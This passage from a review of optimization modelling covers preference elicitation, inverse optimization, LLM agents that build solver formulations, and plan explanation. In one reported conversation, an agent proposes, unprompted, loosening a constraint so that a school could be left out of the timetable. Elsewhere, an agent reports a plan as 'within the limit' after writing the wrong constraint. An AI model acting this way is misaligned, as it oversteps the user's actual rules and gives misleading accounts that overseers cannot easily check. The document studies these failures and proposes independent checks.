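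*New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the study's journal, describes a survey of nearly 28,000 families and staff in which a majority approved. Patel's student poster *Surprise?* (2023) counts only 6,304 responses to what appears to be the same survey, so the larger figure may be the number of people invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents averaged 4.09 if their school got their first choice of start time, 2.73 if it got their second, and 1.84 if it got their third, so a better way of choosing the timetable evidently did not make up for a result they disliked.

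San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. The law required it to act, and its students were learning from home, so the new times could begin when the schools reopened. The project shows that officials can find an acceptable plan this way, but it does not show how much of the difference from Boston was due to the spreadsheet.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

All of this assumes that people have an $r$ to report. Psychologists have long found that people often work out what they prefer while they are choosing. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews that research and reports the same behavior in people using a chat program to schedule meetings. For example, someone may realize that they want a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of meetings in a row. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a practitioner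 who had built a system for allocating resources recalled that many participants' priorities changed greatly during the process. Comparing cases had led them to wonder, for instance, whether they should care about poverty rates, because other people might.

If questions help create the answers, whoever writes the questions has some power over the result. For example, decision-makers who are offered a few timetables that all start high school early will express a "preference" for one of them. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes this complaint about San Francisco's system for assigning students to schools. It calls the system "a facade of democracy" because families could state preferences but could hardly challenge the rules that turned those preferences into places.

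Analysts still have reason to ask decision-makers which trade-offs they accept. A superintendent who rejects a timetable after seeing its effect on Everett has a better-informed opinion than before. The analyst can check for undue influence by asking in two ways, such as with swing weights and with a choice between two plans, and showing the person where the answers disagree. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* recommends letting people express preferences about a system's parameters as well as its output, and discuss changes to its design together. Both approaches take time, and the paper's approach also requires an authority that is willing to change the rules.

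### Inferring weights from choices

People who struggle to state a weight may have made decisions for years that imply one. Inverse optimization starts from a decision and looks for an objective that would make that decision the best available.

Take an invented planner who had two timetables to choose from. Plan A has a peak load of 2,400 students and an average change of 12 minutes, and plan B has 2,000 and 25. The planner chose A. If the planner wanted the lowest score, then

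$$2400+12r\le 2000+25r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\ge\frac{400}{13}\approx 31.$$

One minute weighs at least as much as about 31 students. More choices narrow the range:

| Chosen plan | Rejected plan | Implied value of $r$ | Values that fit all choices so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2,400 students, 12 minutes | B: 2,000 students, 25 minutes | at least 31 | 31 or more |
| C: 2,300 students, 14 minutes | D: 2,500 students, 10 minutes | at most 50 | 31 to 50 |
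| E: 2,350 students, 15 minutes | F: 2,150 students, 20 minutes | at least 40 | 40 to 50 |
| G: 2,300 students, 16 minutes | H: 2,450 students, 11 minutes | at most 30 | none |

An analyst who can pick the questions should offer pairs that break even inside the remaining range, as E and F do. The analyst would learn nothing from a pair that breaks even at 10 unless the planner made a mistake.

The fourth choice contradicts the first and the third, so no $r$ fits all four. An analyst could ignore as few choices as possible, which means dropping the fourth and keeping the range 40 to 50. Or the analyst could keep all four and minimize the total number of points by which chosen plans score worse than rejected ones. That total is lowest, at 50, for every $r$ from 31 to 40. The two methods agree only at 40, so how an analyst handles one inconsistent answer can matter as much as the answers themselves.

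For a linear program, the analyst can compare a past plan with every allowed alternative at once. Suppose the planner's problem was to minimize $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$, where $x$ lists the decisions and $c$ their unknown costs. The past plan is $\hat x$, and $c^0$ is a first guess at the costs. The inverse problem is

$$\min_{c,\,y}\ \lVert c-c^0\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top y=c,\quad y\ge 0,\quad c^\top\hat x=b^\top y.$$

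The list $y$ contains one price for each constraint. For any allowed plan $x$,

$$c^\top x=y^\top Ax\ge y^\top b,$$

so no allowed plan can cost less than $b^\top y$. The last condition makes the past plan cost exactly that amount, which proves that it is optimal for the costs $c$. Because $\hat x$ is known, every condition is linear in the unknowns, and an ordinary solver can find the costs closest to the first guess. Analysts must rule out setting all costs to zero, which would make every plan optimal, for example by fixing one cost at 1. If they have many past plans and no costs explain them all, they can minimize the sum of the gaps $c^\top\hat x-b^\top y$ instead of requiring each gap to be zero.

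Suppose a hospital ward must cover at least ten extra shifts, at most six of them with overtime and the rest with agency nurses. Last week the planner used six overtime shifts and four agency shifts. That plan is optimal whenever both costs are positive and an agency shift costs at least as much as an overtime shift, so we can't tell from it how much more the planner thinks an agency shift costs.

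The price argument does not apply directly to whole-number problems such as the school timetable. For these, the analyst requires the chosen timetable to score at least as well as each of the other 59,048. The usual shortcut is to guess the weights and run the solver. If the solver finds a timetable that scores better than the chosen one, the analyst adds that comparison as a constraint, adjusts the weights and runs the solver again.

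The mathematics rests on the assumption that the past decision was a good one, but that decision may have been a mistake or a habit. The planner may also have chosen A because plan B clashed with building work, and the inferred weights would then wrongly show a dislike of disruption. Boston's old timetable would yield weights that favour richer neighbourhoods. Allowing for errors helps with random slips, but not with a bias that runs through all the data. To deal with such a bias, someone has to look at the inferred weights and decide whether to endorse them. The weights might show, for example, that a minute in one neighbourhood counted twice as much as a minute in another in past decisions. That may be the most useful thing the method produces, even if nobody then uses the weights. Analysts can also ask about invented cases, where people have no habits to repeat.

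### Kidneys and donated food

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. A solver looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to break ties. First, 100 people recruited online named characteristics that ought to count. The most common were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. The researchers combined two versions of each characteristic into eight patient profiles, and 289 other people chose one profile from each of the 28 possible pairs.

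To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$P(i\text{ preferred to }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that a participant would choose the first patient about 81 percent of the time. The score reflects how often people choose a patient, not how strongly they feel, so it does not imply that saving the first is four times as important. Nor had anyone compared two patients of one kind with three of another. The solver therefore maximizes the number of transplants first, then holds that number fixed with a constraint and uses the scores to choose among the tied solutions.

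In 20 five-year simulations, about 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the most favoured profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) changed little. Errors in the exact weights therefore do little harm in tie-breaking, as long as the order is right. This does not hold for the school formula, where $r$ values of 48 and 50 select different timetables. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights on real patients. They also note that their instructions gave age as an example of a characteristic, which probably made more people name it.

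For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked 23 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of 412 Food Rescue, over the course of a year, what the charity should take into account when matching donations with recipients. 412 Food Rescue sends surplus food from shops and canteens in Pittsburgh to organizations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers matched over 100 donations on a busy day, often by convenience, and 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations. Weights inferred from the dispatchers' past decisions would have continued this pattern.

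Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors, and a program fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor. Each person later saw both models, with examples of the decisions each model made, and chose the one that represented them better. For people who answered as many as 100 comparisons, the fitted models predicted choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy, according to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017).

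Each model then votes on every donation by ranking the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, the recipient in position $k$ of $m$ gets $m-k$ points. The dispatcher sees the recipients with the most points, along with how each group of participants ranked them. On past donations, the algorithm spread food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without longer journeys. Participants trusted it and considered it fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions.

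Only 15 participants completed every session, and all but one of the original group were white. The people who eat the food took no part, so recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the model-building method influenced the beliefs participants expressed.

### When an average hides a conflict

Suppose half the families in a district value a minute at 10 students and the other half at 90. The average is 50, a value no family holds. It leads to the 7:50 version of the Everett timetable, which the second half prefers, while the first half prefers the 9:30 version. An average of 48 would lead to the 9:30 version, giving the first half its preference instead. A superintendent who sees only the average would not know that the district is split.

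One reply is to keep the disagreement in the system. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same survey to estimate how weights vary across people, and drew new weights at random for each pair that joined the exchange. On average, donations went to patients who ranked higher in the drawn preferences, with a median rank of 3.24 out of 8, compared with 3.66 for a single set of weights and 4.06 for none. The test favours the new method because it judges each donation by the same random preferences that the method used to choose it. The method also makes a patient's chances depend partly on whose values the computer happens to draw, which some patients would find harder to accept than a fixed rule.

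In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) maximize the sum of everyone's welfare subject to a bound on how much any person or group may lose. When preferences fit a weighted sum of known features, this is a well-behaved optimization problem. The bound explicitly protects people whose losses could otherwise be outweighed by others' gains, but someone still has to set it.

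One person can also have conflicting priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that forcing people to choose between two options hides this conflict. Someone torn between the nearest food pantry and the poorest one will still pick one, and the program will record that choice as a preference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided often allowed the program to learn their preferences from considerably fewer questions. But some priorities don't show up in single comparisons. A volunteer who wants every neighbourhood to get its fair share over a year cannot express this by choosing between two pantries for one delivery. WeBuildAI captured part of this priority by including the time since a pantry's last donation. The rest has to go into the model as a rule about the whole plan.

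People may also exaggerate once they know how the system combines their answers. If a district averages weights, a parent can claim that a minute is worth 1,000 students and pull the average up. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggerating no longer helps if the system holds a separate majority vote on each decision and counts only which option each person prefers. But such a vote ignores how much people care, so 51 families with a slight preference outvote 49 whose mornings would become unmanageable.

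## Language models that build and revise the model in conversation

San Francisco's officials could try out timetables because researchers had built them a tool for it. Most organizations have no such researchers, and the people who can build these tools are highly trained. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the solver company Gurobi in which 82 percent of respondents held a master's or doctoral degree. An optimization agent could take over part of these specialists' work. It is a language model that builds or edits an optimization model, runs a solver and discusses the result with the user.

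### From a sentence to a solver

An agent starts from a description in plain words, works out what someone has to decide, and creates a variable for each decision. It collects the numbers, writes the constraints and the objective as formulas, and translates the formulas into code that a solver can read. If the code stops with an error message, the agent can use it to correct the code. Finally, the agent turns the solver's output, such as $x_{3,2}=1$, back into "Everett Middle School: 8:40".

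Ordinary sentences often fit more than one formula. Suppose a superintendent writes that spreading students out should have twice the weight of keeping schools near their present times. An agent could double the peak load and add the average change in minutes. The 9:30 version then easily scores best of the three timetables for Everett. The agent could instead count the peak in hundreds of students, as in the earlier penalty points, before doubling it. The 7:50 version then scores best, but only narrowly, by 59.80 to 59.96. Both formulas match the sentence, so an agent that picks one without asking makes a choice that belongs to the superintendent.

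### How often agents get it right

Agents do very well on short textbook problems and much worse on realistic ones. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists best published results of 97.3 percent on the simple linear problems in NL4Opt, 57 percent on a set of industrial problems, and 31.1 percent on retail problems whose constraints interact. It also reports that 15 to 54 percent of the reference answers in such tests are wrong. It therefore treats the scores as upper limits, although a faulty answer key can also mark a correct formulation as wrong. Language models also have difficulty deriving a problem's numbers from data. The best score on this task in *NLData2Opt* (2026), which tested mostly older models, was 0.77 out of 1.

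OR-License is closer to professional work. Its 31 tasks come from paid projects worth $3.68 million in total. An agent receives the client's original brief and data files and can question a simulated client who knows the business but gives no modelling advice. A hidden program then checks the agent's plan against the client's rules and compares its quality with that of the experts' plan.

Wang and colleagues ran 11 language models five times on each task. The best, Grok 4.6, obeyed all the rules in 88 percent of runs, and the worst in 45 percent. Plans that obeyed the rules were about as good as the experts', at 97 to 101 percent of their quality on average. When every plan that broke a rule was scored as zero, Grok 4.6 scored 0.87 against the experts' 1, and those zeros accounted for about 86 percent of the gap. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the reference plans were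 all ones that clients had accepted. Newer language models may already do better. Still, someone needs to check the plans of an agent that breaks a rule in about one run in eight.

Correct formulations can also be slow to solve. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) compared programs written by 11 language models with experts' programs on 561 tasks. For every language model, most of the correct programs took longer to solve than the experts' did. This matters in conversation because a user who waits half an hour for each timetable will not try many alternatives.

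### An optimal answer to the wrong question

Suppose the transport manager from the earlier example, who assigns three penalty points per hundred students, adds that no school should move by more than half an hour. The agent should add the first of these constraints, but writes the second:

$$c_q\le 30\ \text{ for every school } q\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}c_q\le 30.$$

The second formulation limits only the average change. Of the three Everett timetables, only the 7:50 version meets the manager's condition, with a score of 85.45. The faulty formulation also allows the 9:30 version, which moves Everett by 90 minutes and scores 81.69, and the solver returns that version as optimal. The agent can truthfully report a peak of 2,173 students and an average change of 16.5 minutes, "within the limit of 30".

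Nothing in this exchange would alert the manager to the mistake. "Optimal" means only that no better plan exists for the formulation the solver received. The code ran, so no error message prompted a correction. The mistake also improved the score, and loosening a constraint can never make the best available score worse. Everett's principal would notice a 90-minute move, but a manager who reads totals for 133 schools might not. Someone who can read the formulas could find the error in a minute.

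Such mistakes are common in constraints. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a test on large problems, wrong or missing constraints were the largest group of errors for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39 percent. Typical cases left out a capacity limit. For Claude Fable 5, the largest group was programming mistakes, some of which are easier to notice because they make the program crash. *OptiLoop* (2026) describes programs that run and return an allowed plan but have the wrong costs, for example because the code leaves out a cost that is in the data.

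### Conversations with 436 simulated people

Most of these tests give the agent a complete problem and grade one answer. Drossman and colleagues studied how well an agent helps someone who cannot state the whole problem at the start. Testing this with real people would be expensive and hard to repeat, so they used a language model to simulate them.

Each simulated principal, parent, administrator or transport coordinator rates a timetable $s$ by

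$$U(s)=w_1f_1(s)+w_2f_2(s)+w_3f_3(s),\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1.$$

The first term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the start time of one school. The second is 1 if the peak load stays below a personal limit and 0 otherwise, and the third does the same for the average change. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a timetable with the second-best start time, an acceptable peak and too high an average change scores 0.55.

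Drossman and colleagues wrote 109 such formulas and combined each with two ways of talking and two kinds of feedback, which makes 436 simulated people. Half speak vaguely, for example about hard mornings for families, and half give figures. For each new timetable, half learn only whether it is the best possible for them, while the others also learn which of their goals it meets. They never tell the agent their formula. A conversation ends when the simulated person reaches their best score or decides to stop, or after 20 turns.

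The researchers compared four agent designs, all using the language model GPT-4.1. They also ran the weakest and strongest designs with two other language models, bringing the total to eight agents and 3,488 conversations.

| What the agent has | Found an optimal timetable | Average share of the best possible score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about the problem; writes its own code | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
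| A description of the problem and a base formulation; writes code to change it | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| The same, with the solver's output as a readable timetable | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| The same, with four fixed tools instead of free code | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The first design, which resembles an ordinary chatbot, often tried timetables one at a time instead of formulating an optimization problem. This can work with ten schools but not with hundreds. The second design sometimes misread the solver's output and presented a timetable the solver had never produced, and the simulated person then responded to that timetable.

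Conversation made a larger difference than design. When the best agent could reply only once, it found an optimal timetable for 16.7 percent of the simulated people, though the opening timetable was already optimal for 8.3 percent. Telling the simulated people to share everything at the start raised this only to 26.3 percent. For example, someone might ask for a later start and object to the crowded time slot only after seeing it. Speaking precisely helped, but less than continuing to talk. In full conversations, the success rate was 73.4 percent for precise speakers and 56.9 percent for vague ones.

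The software tells the simulated users when they have reached the best possible timetable. Without that information, a real principal might stop at the first decent one or keep looking for a better one that doesn't exist. The simulated users also care only about quantities that the base formulation already contains. None of them has, for example, children at two schools, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a user needs something the designers left out. Language models play both the agent and the user, so the two may understand each other more easily than an agent and a parent would.

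The advantage of careful design also depends on the language model. The strongest design beat the weakest by 34.4 to 11.0 percent with GPT-3.5, 65.1 to 31.4 percent with GPT-4.1, and 63.3 to 44.7 percent with GPT-5. Its lead in average score shrank from 36 to 15 to 6 percent across the three models. Drossman and colleagues had tuned their instructions and tools for GPT-4.1, so retuning them might help newer language models. But most of the experiments date from the summer of 2025, and an ordinary chatbot may have caught up further since.

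### Four tools instead of free code

One conversation shows what the tools are for. A simulated principal of Everett asked the third agent to spread students out more. The agent suggested, among other things, leaving some schools without a start time "to illustrate just how tight things are", and the principal agreed. The agent then changed one constraint so that McCoppin, one of the ten schools, had at most one start time instead of exactly one. A solver could then lower the peak load by giving McCoppin no start time, which would leave its children out of the timetable. The agent also used the wrong number for Everett in the list of schools.

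The fourth agent cannot write code. It can only choose one of four operations and fill in the details:

| Tool | A request that might lead to it | Effect on the formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix or forbid a school's start time | "Everett can't start at 7:50" | Sets one $x_{q,t}$ to 1 or 0 |
| Change an objective's weight | "Keep transport costs down" | Changes $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| Limit an objective | "No more than 2,100 students at once" | Adds an upper limit on the peak load or the average change |
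| Remove a constraint | "Forget what I said about Everett" | Deletes an earlier addition |

The designers wrote and checked the code behind each tool. No tool changes the rule that every school gets exactly one start time, so the agent can't break it. The agent can still add conditions that no timetable satisfies. When the simulated principal wanted Everett to start at 9:30 with less disruption for everyone else, the solver found no timetable with an average change below 16 minutes. The agent reported this and offered to relax the limit or try an 8:40 start.

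A valid formulation can still fail to match what the user asked for. An agent with these tools could misread the transport manager and put the half-hour limit on the average, instead of forbidding every start time more than half an hour from each school's present one. It also has no tool for requiring two schools to start at different times, which a parent might want so that one adult can drive to both. The designers have to foresee what people will ask for, and an agent that writes its own code is more flexible when they don't.

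### Requests with missing or wrong facts

A user may also leave out a fact or get one wrong. Before building their meeting scheduler, MeetMate, Lawless and colleagues asked 64 employees of a large technology company to write meeting requests as if to a chat program. Of 114 first requests, 57 percent left out the meeting's length and 28 percent left out a time frame. The employees' calendars also lacked much of the information that mattered, such as when someone had to pick up a child.

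MeetMate asks for a meeting's length and attendees in a form before the chat begins. A language model then turns each wish into a short program that checks whether a possible time meets it. The model keeps the wishes in order of priority, and a search finds the times that best satisfy the list. With GPT-4, 97 percent of these programs ran, and about 96 percent of the times they accepted met the wish. A separate check decides whether the system has the information to honour a wish. For example, it lacks the information to honour a wish to meet on a sunny day. That check was right only about 80 percent of the time. In a trial with ten people, explanations of the suggested times helped them understand the system and say what they wanted. But they could not see the list of priorities, so they could not directly check how the system had ranked their wishes.

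*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks at descriptions that contain mistakes. In one of its examples, a production planner reports normal capacity but forgets about scheduled overtime. Suppose a factory must deliver 120 units. It can make 100 in normal hours at $50 each and 30 more in overtime at $60 each, while an outside supplier charges $80 each. If the planner leaves out the overtime, an agent that translates the description correctly will leave it out too, and the solver will buy 20 units from the supplier, for a total cost of $6,600. If the planner includes it, the same correct translation gives a total of $6,200.

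AMAO first tries to repair a planner's description of the problem from context. If the planner gives a budget of "approximately 80" and another sentence implies exactly 100, the system can correct the budget. She and colleagues planted errors in textbook problems and trained language models to find and fix them. With the largest model they trained, the share of correct final answers rose from 32.5 to 60.4 percent.

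Of the 414 test descriptions, 323 contained at least one error whose correction could not be determined from the text. The trained model still restored the original problem's content for 80 percent of such errors. It may have learned how the researchers' software plants errors, and real planners may forget other things. Plausible guesses are also risky in practice, because the planner may never learn that the system guessed.

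In AMAO's second stage, an agent asks the user for missing facts when a language model judges that the description doesn't settle every correction. The judge sent 320 descriptions to this stage but missed 37 others that needed it. With a smaller trained model, the questions raised the share of correct answers from 47.1 to 73.2 percent. The researchers calculated this figure by combining recorded results from the separate stages, and a program with fixed rules simulated the user. Correcting one fact could also damage the rest of a description. When the researchers removed the instruction to preserve everything else, the agent got 99 percent of the missing facts right but only 84 percent of the complete descriptions. With the instruction, it got an average of 93 percent of the complete descriptions right, although the result varied considerably from run to run.

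### Requests with unclear priorities

Even when the facts are right, a user still has to say how to trade delay against cost. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system for expressing such preferences at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The agent turns a remark such as "find something in between" into weights, priorities, targets or limits, depending on what the company's solver accepts. It shows the user this translation along with the new plan. The agent cannot change the rest of the formulation, so it can't drop a constraint.

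In simulations, a language model again played the decision-maker. It reviewed about five to seven plans with ParetoChat, compared with roughly nine to 25 with two older interactive methods that ask for targets or for which measures to improve. But ParetoChat's final plans were less consistently good. When each further improvement in a measure counted for less than the last, its final plans were worse on average than those from both older methods on all four types of problem. On one problem with three objectives, ParetoChat found the best plan in 1 of 30 runs, but this rose to 9 of 30 when the simulated decision-maker was told to continue for at least 15 rounds.

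Ceyhan also tried the system on past orders, including a case with 449 orders and 284 couriers. The user asked for the least delivery delay, and then asked how low it could go. The agent gave delay 80 percent of the weight both times and returned the same plan, with 288 minutes of delay in total. At 90 percent, the delay fell to 285 minutes. The agent stopped mixing delay with the other measures only when the user asked for the "lexicographic" method, which minimizes one measure first and considers the others afterwards. That plan also had 285 minutes of delay, so the misunderstanding made little difference here. The user could see what had gone wrong because the weights were visible, but had to use a technical term to correct it, which the chat was supposed to make unnecessary.

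Jovine and colleagues start from plans that a solver has already found. Besides the version of LISTEN that adjusts weights, they built one that runs a tournament, in which a language model reads the person's written priorities, picks a favourite from each of several random batches, and then chooses among the favourites. They tested both versions on two flight searches, a choice of headphones and the 4,938 exam timetables. For each task, one expert wrote down priorities and ranked a few of the best options. LISTEN's choices tended to rank higher than those from random selection, an equal-weight average, or asking the language model to rank everything at once.

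When a few other people chose using the same written priorities, many of their first choices were not on the expert's list. Even a detailed statement of what someone wants leaves a lot open. When the researchers removed the statement, a Llama language model generally chose worse. The other model, a small version of Gemini, often did about as well as before, which suggests that many of its choices reflected a general idea of a good flight or exam timetable. A user who gets a sensible recommendation may wrongly conclude that the system has understood their wishes.

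### Who questions the request

Without an optimization agent, many people would have no optimization at all, because only some organizations can afford specialists. A small charity that plans its deliveries by habit might gain from an agent that is usually right, if its mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A principal can also use an agent to see how a later school start would affect the rest of the district, without committing anyone to it.

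Besides translating a first request, specialists look for what it leaves out, as the modellers whom Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell interviewed had learned to do. A good modeller might tell a school district that peak load is a poor proxy for the number of buses, or ask who will look after the children if a school finishes two hours earlier. The experiments with agents barely test this skill, because their simulated users have a fixed goal or problem. An agent succeeds by serving it and gets no credit for persuading a user that the goal is mistaken. In the McCoppin conversation, the agent itself proposed the change that a modeller should have refused.

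Drossman and colleagues expect specialists to move from holding individual conversations to designing the tools and instructions. One modeller's work could then serve every principal in a district, and the rules that make a timetable valid would be in place before any conversation starts. This arrangement protects against broken formulations, but nobody with training hears the individual request. For a timetable that affects thousands of families, a district should still have a modeller read the final formulation and talk to the people who asked for it.

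An easier safeguard is to test the finished plan separately, as the hidden checkers in OR-License do. A few lines of code can confirm that every school has exactly one start time and that no start time has moved by more than half an hour. This check would catch both the McCoppin error and the misplaced limit, however complicated the formulation had become. Someone other than the agent should write the check, since an agent that has misread a rule may repeat its mistake there. The check also covers only the rules that people remembered to write down.

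## Explaining an optimal plan to the person who must approve it

A plan can pass every automatic check and still puzzle the person who has to sign it. A superintendent who asks why Everett starts at 7:50 gets little help from a page of weights and constraints, even though the answer follows from them. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, criticize their field for assuming that access to the mathematics is explanation enough. A delivery driver who expected one route and got another needs to hear that roadworks block the first, and has no use for an account of the algorithm. They distinguish four roles, each with its own questions:

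| Role | Typical question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Does the model capture our rules and costs? | Tests of the model, and a list of the limits that cost most |
| Operator | Will this route fail if traffic rises by 15 percent? | A new run with changed data |
| Affected person | Why did I get this shift, and what would change it? | A comparison with the shift the person wanted |
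| Overseer | Can you prove that the fairness rules applied? | A separate check of the final plan |

A manager who approves a weekly plan is usually an operator in this scheme, but must also answer the people it affects. Aydın and colleagues argue from cases in delivery, surgery and disaster relief, and do not test any explanations.

### Desks and shelves

Suppose a workshop makes desks and shelves. Either takes an hour of work. A desk needs two wooden panels and earns $30, while a shelf needs one panel and earns $20. This week there are 40 hours and 60 panels. With $x$ desks and $y$ shelves, the problem is

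$$\max\ 30x+20y\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 40,\quad 2x+y\le 60,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

The best plan is 20 desks and 20 shelves, worth $1,000. The manager can confirm this without knowing how a solver works, by multiplying each limit by 10 and adding the two:

$$30x+20y=10(x+y)+10(2x+y)\le 10\cdot 40+10\cdot 60=1000.$$

The two tens are shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the best result would improve with one more unit of a resource. With one more hour, the workshop would make two more shelves and one fewer desk, gaining $40 and losing $30, for a net gain of $10. With one more panel, it would make one more desk and one fewer shelf, which also adds $10.

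Shadow prices hold only within a range, and each range below assumes that the other resource stays as it is.

| Resource | Worth $10 per unit | Worth below that range | Worth above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours (now 40) | from 30 to 60 | $30 | nothing |
| Panels (now 60) | from 40 to 80 | $20 | nothing |

Beyond 60 hours, the workshop runs out of panels even if it makes only shelves. A second 40-hour shift would therefore add $200, not the $400 that a manager who saw only the $10 figure might expect.

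Shadow prices, like the prices in inverse optimization, are calculated as if quantities could be fractions. If the workshop can sell only whole desks and shelves, an extra half-hour is worth nothing, although it would be worth $5 at the shadow price. In that case, an analyst has to change the data and run the solver again.

### "Why not thirty desks?"

People often ask why a plan differs from the one they expected. To answer such a contrastive question, an analyst adds the expected plan as a constraint and solves again. Suppose a manager expected the workshop to make 30 desks, but the optimal plan is 20 desks and 20 shelves, which earns $1,000. Thirty desks use all 60 panels, so the workshop makes no shelves and earns $900. The analyst can explain the difference without a formula by saying that the ten additional desks bring in $300, but their panels would have made 20 shelves worth $400.

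The manager may then ask what would have to change for 30 desks to be the best plan. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the data, preferably a small one, that would produce that result. If the profit on a desk is $p$, the present plan is worth $20p+400$ and the 30-desk plan $30p$, so the profit on a desk has to reach $40. Ten more panels would also make 30 desks optimal, because the best plan with 70 panels is 30 desks and 10 shelves, worth $1,100. The second answer is more useful to a workshop that can buy wood but can't raise its prices.

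Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, distinguish three kinds of counterfactual, which give different answers about the desks:

| Kind | What it requires | Profit per desk |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one of the best plans has 30 desks | $40 |
| Strong | Every best plan has 30 desks | anything above $40 |
| Relative | A 30-desk plan earns as much as the present plan earns today | $33.33 |

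At exactly $40 the two plans tie, and the solver may return either. At $33.33 the 30-desk plan earns $1,000 and the present plan about $1,067, so the solver would still return the present plan.

The difference between weak, relative and strong counterfactuals can cost someone money. In a small version of a model that chooses food for the World Food Programme, Kurtz and colleagues consider a supplier that sold nothing and asked which price cuts would get it an order for beans and rice. The weak answer was to cut the price of beans from 1,434 to 150 and rice from 1,336 to 75, but the solver still bought only wheat from the competitor, because the plans tied. The relative answer was to cut the price of wheat from 500 to 29, after which the solver bought the supplier's wheat but no beans or rice. The solver found no strong answer within two hours. On the full-size problem, relative counterfactuals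 took milliseconds and weak ones up to a minute, while many of the strong ones could not be confirmed. The quickest explanation to compute therefore gives the weakest guarantee, and whoever passes it on should say so. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the weak and strong kinds to whole-number problems.

A counterfactual also has to be about something that can change. Aydın and colleagues give the example of telling job applicants that they would have been hired if they were younger, which doesn't help them and may turn them against the system.

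### When no plan is possible

Suppose the sales team has promised 25 desks and 20 shelves, and the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. In a model with thousands of constraints, a manager learns almost nothing from that alone. A better report lists an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of constraints that cannot all hold, although the rest could if any one were dropped.

One way to find such a group is the deletion filter, which removes constraints one at a time and checks whether the remaining ones can all be met together. If they still conflict, the removed constraint stays out; otherwise, it goes back in.

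| Constraint removed | Constraints still in force | Can they be met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 60 panels, 25 desks, 20 shelves | No, they need 70 panels | Leave it out |
| 60 panels | 25 desks, 20 shelves | Yes | Put it back |
| 25 desks | 60 panels, 20 shelves | Yes | Put it back |
| 20 shelves | 60 panels, 25 desks | Yes | Put it back |

The manager learns that 60 panels aren't enough to make the promised 25 desks and 20 shelves. This is a minimal conflict, but not the only one, because the furniture also takes 45 hours to make, which is more than the workshop has. A manager who buys ten more panels will discover the shortage of time after running the solver again.

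A solver can also look for the smallest repair. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) does this by relaxing chosen limits and minimizing the total change. If only the two promises can change, the smallest repair is to deliver five fewer desks. If a missing desk counts three times as much as a missing shelf, the best repair is to deliver ten fewer shelves instead. Someone has to set those weights too, because they determine which customer receives less than promised.

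DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes how a large, unnamed manufacturer adopted such methods. Dozens of production planners had each kept their own spreadsheet, and a coordinator reconciled them by hand. In one meeting, a planner asked for at least 600 units of a product. Another said no product could exceed 40 percent of the plant's output, and a third said the plant could make only 1,000 units. In the past, somebody would have quietly adjusted a forecast. This time the solver listed the three conflicting constraints, and the first planner eventually said some deliveries might move to the following month. DeJans believes the list made this easier because nobody was being accused.

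DeJans's team also put prices on constraints that planners insisted on keeping, by allowing violations at a penalty. A procurement manager found that a minimum purchase agreed three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon. Planners could also choose among several near-optimal plans. In one case the third-best plan cost 0.3 percent in margin but avoided a troublesome switch between products.

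Over two years the company gained more than 40,000 finished units a year and nearly $400 million in profit. DeJans says planners adopted the system because they could follow its reasoning and stay in charge of the plan. This is one practitioner's account, with no comparison plant, and DeJans now works for Gurobi, which sells solvers. The company also replaced disconnected spreadsheets with one shared model, which could account for much of the profit regardless of what the system showed planners. The account is better evidence of why planners accepted the model, since DeJans watched them change their minds after seeing a conflict or a price.

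### Plans that follow a simple rule

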